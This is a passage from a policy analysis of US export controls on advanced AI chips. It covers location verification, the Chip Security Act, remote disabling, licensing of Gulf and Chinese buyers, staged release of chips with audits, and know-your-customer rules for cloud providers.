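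Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their chips for BIS audits. The evidence therefore comes from the customers, through Nvidia's software. Signed replies are harder to falsify than a spreadsheet, but the evidence would be stronger if BIS received the results directly from servers it trusted.

Officials also need to know where each chip should be, but no general register records this yet. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central list of serial numbers and owners, which could also expose contradictions between companies' reports. The list would be difficult to keep accurate because chips are resold abroad, and BIS would need resellers and foreign governments to report those sales.

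### The Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, says Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need ten more full-time employees to carry out the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

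The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) offered a revised text for the House version in June. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In mid-November negotiators were still discussing the chip provisions and expected a final text in December, so the Act was not yet law at the start of December.

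Under the June text, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips within a year. The mechanism could be a delay-based check, an on-site audit, or a statement from an American company that it still controls its chips, so not every chip would have to report its location. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and could waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too much.

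*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, identifies several weaknesses in the March version. That version extends the original deadline from 180 days to a year. It requires "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random. It lets Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and end user but doesn't require it to. Rehman is right that the record should be compulsory, because a location check is of little use without an approved location to compare it with.

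The June text is also weaker on reporting. The March text required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June text, the rule "may include" this requirement. If Commerce left it out, no one would have to tell the government when a chip failed its check.

### A chip in the right place with the wrong user

Suppose a chip in the Malaysian state of Johor answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds every week, which shows that it is within 200 km of the server. A Chinese company then buys the data center operator. The operator rents the chip to a customer in Shenzhen, who uses it to design medicines and later weapons. The chip still passes every check because its key and location have not changed.

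After smuggling, Congress worries most about remote use of chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this use, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be.

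Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat the user and the use as separate problems. Company filings can reveal an owner, and audits of a cloud company can show how much computing power it gave each customer. Comparing the declared use with the customer's business can expose an implausible claim. They rate delay-based location checks as highly effective, cloud audits as moderately effective and business comparisons as weak.

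A chip could help with these questions if it recorded some of its work, as Shavit proposed for large training runs. If an operator said its chips were answering questions for an online shop, but thousands of them had worked together at full load for weeks, officials would have good reason to doubt the claim. The record still wouldn't show the work's purpose, because the same model of protein behavior might serve a drug company or a weapons laboratory. Detailed records could also expose customers' trade secrets, so a reporting system would have to provide enough information to identify a large training run without revealing the model.

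### Security, privacy, sovereignty and sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require Fleet Intelligence makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is fairer, at least if it means untested against owners who want to cheat.

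Any new connection to a chip could also give attackers a way in. Avellar and Grunewald would keep the location software largely separate from the rest of the chip, and the June text requires Commerce to study whether the mechanisms create new vulnerabilities. Privacy is easier to protect during the check itself, which needs only a signature and a time, not the customer's data. A central register is more sensitive, because a spy who stole it would learn where the world's AI chips are and who uses them.

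Foreign governments may resent American monitoring of machines in their countries, especially because the June text exempts chips in the United States. Supporters can reply that buyers already accept inspections as a condition of sale, and that a network message is less intrusive than an inspector. The text calls for Commerce to explain how the rules would work in countries with strict laws on privacy or on keeping data within their borders. That may satisfy a government worried about paperwork, but probably not one that objects to American control.

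The industry also fears losing exports. Three companies that develop tracking technology replied in a letter to Congress that better verification would increase sales and speed up approvals. They acknowledged that they would benefit, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report. The original bill, the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), likewise suggested that verification could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. This is plausible if Commerce relaxes its licensing for chips that pass the checks. The June text only asks Commerce to recommend whether to relax it, so buyers would accept the monitoring before knowing what they would get in return.

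### Switching chips off

Remote disabling would let officials act on chips already in a buyer's possession when the buyer loses its trusted status. The manufacturer could send the chips a command to stop working, but the buyer could disconnect them before the command arrived. A stronger design would give each chip a temporary permit, and the chip would stop working when the permit expired unless it had received a new one.

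Shorter permits limit how much computing an operator can do after withdrawal. An operator with 10,000 H100s needs about 29 days for a training run of 10^25 operations, so a 30-day permit issued just before withdrawal would leave time to finish. A one-day permit would leave time for about 3 percent of the run. But with one-day permits, a day-long failure of the permit system could shut down every honest customer too.

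Even a low error rate would also add up. Suppose 100,000 chips renew their permits every week and one renewal in 10,000 fails by mistake. That would wrongly stop about 520 chips a year, more than the roughly 450 that would need replacing at the failure rate in the American supercomputing study.

Supporters make a strong case that disabling diverted chips would deter diversion. A chip that will soon stop working is worth much less to a smuggler, so disabling reduces the gain from diversion as well as making withdrawal more serious. It would also deter a front company that has no future business to lose.

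The strongest argument against an off switch is that somebody has to control it. An attacker who gained access could shut down computers in hospitals and banks as well as military ones. A government could also use the switch in a trade dispute. SK hynix's negotiations over Dalian show how quickly a security licence can become tied to investment. Buyers who fear this may choose chips from another country, even if those chips are slower.

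Huizenga's June text avoids the dispute by stating that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a "kill switch", a geographical lock or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It doesn't ban such features either. Secure disabling might need a dedicated processor built into each new chip. The 2025 study of verification mechanisms argues that a strong enough version could enforce rules remotely and make location checks unnecessary. But it would not cover chips that buyers already have.

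A narrower version would let only the owner request a shutdown. That would help an honest operator whose chips were stolen, and give it a reason to report the theft quickly. It would not stop an operator that had lost its certificate from continuing to run its chips.

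## What the record implies for allocating frontier compute

A buyer's chips keep running after a government withdraws its certificate, so it matters a great deal how many chips are released in the first place. Chipmakers and governments share control over that number. Nvidia and other makers choose which orders to fill, the US government licenses many of the sales, and the buyer's government can stop the chips at its border. Since late 2025, each has held up sales that another wanted.

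The US government also promotes exports through the American AI Exports Program, which an executive order created in July 2025. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a package of chips, cloud services, AI models and security measures. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and the government can help with loans and diplomacy. A chosen package still has to comply with export controls, so the programme doesn't allocate any chips by itself. It could make controls easier to enforce if the packages included inventories and audits from the start. But Commerce would be promoting a sale while one of its own bureaus, BIS, vetted the buyer.

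### Named companies in the Gulf

In November 2025 Commerce authorised Abu Dhabi-backed G42 and Saudi government-backed Humain to receive up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). The approvals rested on earlier agreements between the governments. Humain had said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its approval covered about 6 percent of that number. In October 2026 Humain announced a programme to install about 27,000 chips, starting late that year, with large-scale deployments from mid-2027.

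G42 is developing Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster on what should become the largest AI campus outside the United States. In July 2026, G42 stopped needing US export licences to receive advanced chips. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the exemption covers the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, Core42, and American firms operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI. The UAE is the first Arab country to receive this favoured export status, according to Ata, in *Major US boost for UAE*.

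The UAE's limit of 35,000 chips was lifted after eight months. This looks like a release in stages, but the reasons Freifeld gives are the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investment there, which have little to do with how G42 handled its first chips. They may still be good reasons to favour an ally.

G42 also has nine months to "become American" (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). If that means moving its headquarters, American courts could reach it more easily, but its owners in Abu Dhabi could still replace its managers. Critics fear that G42 will rent its chips to Chinese companies, a concern that the November 2026 rule on remote access partly addresses.

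In one sentence of the July rule, BIS promises to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the Commerce Secretary testify about the rule. The connection doesn't show why BIS included the sentence, but BIS could answer suspicions about its motives more easily if it published its criteria and showed how a favoured firm had met them.

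### China's share of the chips

The January 2026 rule on sales to China is much more explicit about quantities. Until then, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for chips as powerful as the H200. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the speed at which they exchange data with their memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies, but the newer B200 does not.

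For each product, an exporter can send China and Macau no more than 50 percent of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Americans have received a million units of a chip, up to 500,000 can go to China, a third of the combined total. The rule counts American sales since the product's launch, so an established chip starts with a large allowance, which grows with further American sales. A second chip with a million American sales would add another 500,000, so the rule ties China's supply to American demand but sets no overall limit.

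The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips beyond normal lead times. BIS can test this by comparing the exporter's order book with its delivery dates. The exporter must also certify that making the chips for China won't divert factory capacity from American users. This is harder to test because BIS would have to know what the factories would otherwise have produced.

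These conditions decide who gets scarce chips first, which is a different question from whether the Chinese buyer is safe. An American surplus would satisfy them even if the buyer were dangerous. The exporter therefore has to vet the buyer as well, and give BIS:

- confirmation that the chips are not for military or weapons use;
- a description of how the buyer screens its own customers;
- a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places;
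- a description of the physical security at the buyer's site.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't pass trained models to undisclosed users without BIS's agreement.

Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory selects and tests a sample of the chips. This should reveal whether they are more powerful than the exporter declared, but it provides no information about the buyer. The rule requires no inventory reports or visits after delivery, though BIS can verify the exporter's statements by any method it chooses and attach conditions to individual licences.

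### The argument over selling

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a January hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia sold it chips without restrictions. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that the expert witnesses also warned of the military risk. The H200 rule doesn't allow unrestricted sales, so Mast's argument is stronger against a large allowance than a small one. A week later, his committee voted 42 to 2 for his bill requiring licences for certain chips, according to Roll Call (2026).

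David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post saying that the bill would handicap the president's ability to position the United States against China, according to ArcaMax. Trump emphasised that the United States would receive 25 percent of the money. Supporters also argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing seems to take that possibility seriously, since it has restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence, but those restrictions also limit how dependent sales can make Chinese companies.

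The US government collects its 25 percent as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier licensing policy covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States, where the laboratory tests them and the government taxes them, before sending them to China. The tariff gives the government a financial interest in approving the buyers it vets. Ukraine had a similar conflict of interest when it licensed its own arms company's sale to Burkina Faso.

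### Approved, stored and delivered

BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send. The figures come from licensing records that Mast released in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That six-month total is more than six times CNAS's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024.

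Far fewer H200s reached China than the US had approved. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, called the shipments "trivial" (ChinaTechNews, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. It also reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

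At $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, about 9 percent of the number approved. The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with this, because that many would cost $18 billion at the same price. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sold, or the reported number may be too high.

Stored chips are also a security problem. Export applications describe security at the buyer's site, but a warehouse may have different guards and a different owner, like the Beijing warehouse that BIS approved in 2009. Some of the chips may stay outside the mainland for a long time. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. They can't easily move those chips to their data centers in other countries, because under the January rule BIS still presumes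 it will refuse licences for Chinese companies outside China and Macau.

### A buyer approved for 100,000 chips

Suppose BIS approves an operator for 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. BIS could release them all after a satisfactory site visit, or release 25,000 after the visit and another 25,000 each time the operator passes an audit of the chips it already has. Assume that each audit costs $250,000 and that releases are 45 days apart.

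| | One release | Four releases |
|---|---|---|
| Chips exposed before the first audit | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Value of those chips | $3 billion | $750 million |
| Average wait per chip | None | 67.5 days |
| Cost of waiting | None | Up to about $111 million |
| Audits, including one after the last release | One, for $250,000 | Four, for $1 million |

The cost of waiting assumes that the operator has already paid for the chips and that they lose their value evenly over five years, or about $16.44 a day:

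25,000 × (45 + 90 + 135) × $16.44 ≈ $111 million

That is 3.7 percent of the purchase price. An operator that could install only 25,000 chips every 45 days would lose almost nothing, because its building wouldn't be ready for the rest. But if the building was ready, the delay would cost far more than the audits. Shortening the interval to 30 days would save about $37 million, enough to pay for nearly 150 more audits, so hiring too few auditors would cost more than it saved.

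A front company that sold every chip on arrival would get 25,000 instead of 100,000 if the first audit caught it. Real audits sometimes fail. If each had a 70 percent chance of discovering the fraud, the average loss would be

25,000 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³) ≈ 35,400 chips

This assumes that one failed audit doesn't make the next more likely to fail. If whatever fooled the first auditor also fooled the others, the average loss would rise to 47,500. BIS could reduce that risk by sending a different auditor each time.

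Staged release works less well against a patient buyer, who can pass three audits and then divert all 100,000 chips after the last release. BIS therefore has to keep auditing after that, and it needs something else to withhold, such as access to the next generation of chips.

The audits also come too late to prevent misuse of the computing power. If the chips were as fast as H100s, 25,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 12 days, so the operator could finish three before the first audit. To prevent even one, BIS would have to limit the first release to about 6,500 chips or monitor their use from the start.

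### Writing a better certificate

An approval should name the site and the permitted use as well as the firm. Guatemala's armed vehicles showed that an inspector can count the goods and still miss their misuse. A data center operator can't list every job in advance, because its customers change too often. But BIS could limit how much computing power any one customer may use without further approval, and an auditor could use the operator's logs to check that the limit was followed.

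BIS should also review a licence when the buyer's status or ownership changes. Some of the Chinese companies were added to the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Pentagon's list uses a different test from the ban on military end users, so a listing doesn't prove that an approval was wrong, but it is a good reason to review the approval. So is a new controlling owner, like the one in Dalian. A scheme could pause deliveries automatically after such a change, and staged release would help because BIS would still have chips to hold back.

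Matching records from the seller, the operator and the host country would show where to start looking for missing chips. Suppose the seller reports shipping 25,000 chips, but the host's customs office and the operator each report 24,200. The other 800 probably disappeared before they reached the border. If customs reports 25,000 and only the operator reports 24,200, investigators should start inside the country. The comparison has to use serial numbers and happen at each shipment, because annual totals like those reported for chemicals can hide a theft among clerical errors.

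Intermediaries need checking too, because an honest final buyer can't account for chips that an intermediary never delivers. The approval should therefore name every company that will hold the chips on the way. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its Chinese sales, though the committee has not shown that those companies smuggled anything.

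Small buyers need a way in that costs less than full certification. The Diffusion Rule offered them a yearly exemption. Staged release could also let them in, with a new operator starting with perhaps 500 chips and earning larger releases by passing audits. BIS would then judge a firm by how it treats its chips rather than by its size or connections. One owner could set up many small companies to get around the limits, so BIS would have to count related buyers together and share its records with host governments.

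Penalties work better if officials set them in advance. BIS's fixed deadlines for checks in China had a clearer effect than its discretion over unverified buyers in the Russia-related checks. In a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed going further by revoking a licence automatically after a verified breach. Automatic revocation suits a buyer who lied or refused an inspection. For missing chips, an automatic pause would be better, so that honest operators still report thefts.

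Somebody other than the seller should do the audits, because the seller profits from the orders. The January rule contains a suitable standard, but applies it only to the laboratories. The laboratories can't have a financial stake in the exporter or the buyer, can't earn anything from the sale except their fees, and can have their status withdrawn by BIS. BIS could apply the same standard to firms that audit data centers. BIS should also choose the auditor itself, because an auditor that depends on the exporter for its next job may be reluctant to report a problem.

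### Vetting the customer instead of the owner

Governments could also shift their attention from who owns the chips to who uses them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes borrowing a practice from banking. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change over time so that it covers developers of the most advanced models without burdening everybody else.

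The main attraction of renting out chips through the cloud, rather than exporting them, is that the cloud company can end a customer's access at any time. A government that has allowed the export of 100,000 chips may never get them back. If an American cloud company rented out those chips instead, it could cut off a customer that lost its approval, though the customer could keep the models it had already trained. The government could also adjust how much computing a customer may use from month to month.

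American policy has moved in this direction. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The January 2026 rule made Chinese buyers' screening of their own customers part of the licence application. The November rule goes further, but its fixed threshold lacks the flexibility that Egan and Heim wanted. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese and other covered customers from the rest, which would also help inspectors know which machines to examine.

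But customer vetting can't replace vetting the owner, because the owner does the vetting. Under the January rule, Tencent would have to screen the companies that rent its chips, and BIS would depend on Tencent's honesty and its willingness to refuse Chinese customers on American instructions. This is much more convincing when the cloud company is in a country whose courts and inspectors can examine its records. Even then, a customer might spread its work across several providers, none of which would see the total. To catch this, providers would have to report to a common authority, which raises the same worries about trade secrets as having the chips keep detailed records.

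### Buyers, sceptics and host governments

The case for exporting widely to approved buyers is partly about competition. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants American technology adopted around the world for legitimate commercial purposes. Refusing a trustworthy buyer can also harm security, if the buyer turns to a supplier that doesn't vet its customers or allow audits. The record supports exporting widely only where buyers are checked after approval, and those checks were the weak point of the Validated End-User (VEU) programme in China.

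Banks and Warren, by contrast, asked Commerce to pause licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia until BIS had verified the end users in person. They argue that if Nvidia couldn't detect diversion by its customers in Southeast Asia, it is unlikely to enforce the conditions on chips sent straight to China. This is a strong argument against trusting the seller, but a weaker one for thinking direct sales are riskier, because a declared Chinese buyer has no need to hide where the chips are, only what it does with them. In-person checks would also take a long time with so few inspectors.

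According to MeriTalk, Mast wants American and allied companies to get the best chips without having to compete with Chinese buyers. That priority makes sense during a shortage, but it doesn't help decide who should get chips once there are enough for everyone.

The governments that receive the chips object instead to what inspections could reveal. Hospitals, banks and ministries may all use the same data center, so a foreign inspector who examines its customers could learn a good deal about the country. The rules are also one-sided, because American officials inspect foreign data centers but foreign officials don't inspect American ones. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors work for an international body, and the United States has to admit them too.

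A host government could reasonably ask for its own officials to attend inspections, for an auditor that both countries accept, and for inspectors to see customers' identities and total use but not their data. The United States could agree to all of this without making the chip count less reliable. It shouldn't let the host choose which rooms inspectors see, as Jordan in effect did with the Swiss. If a government insists on that, BIS could still offer smaller releases under ordinary licences, so that fewer chips are at risk in places it can't check.
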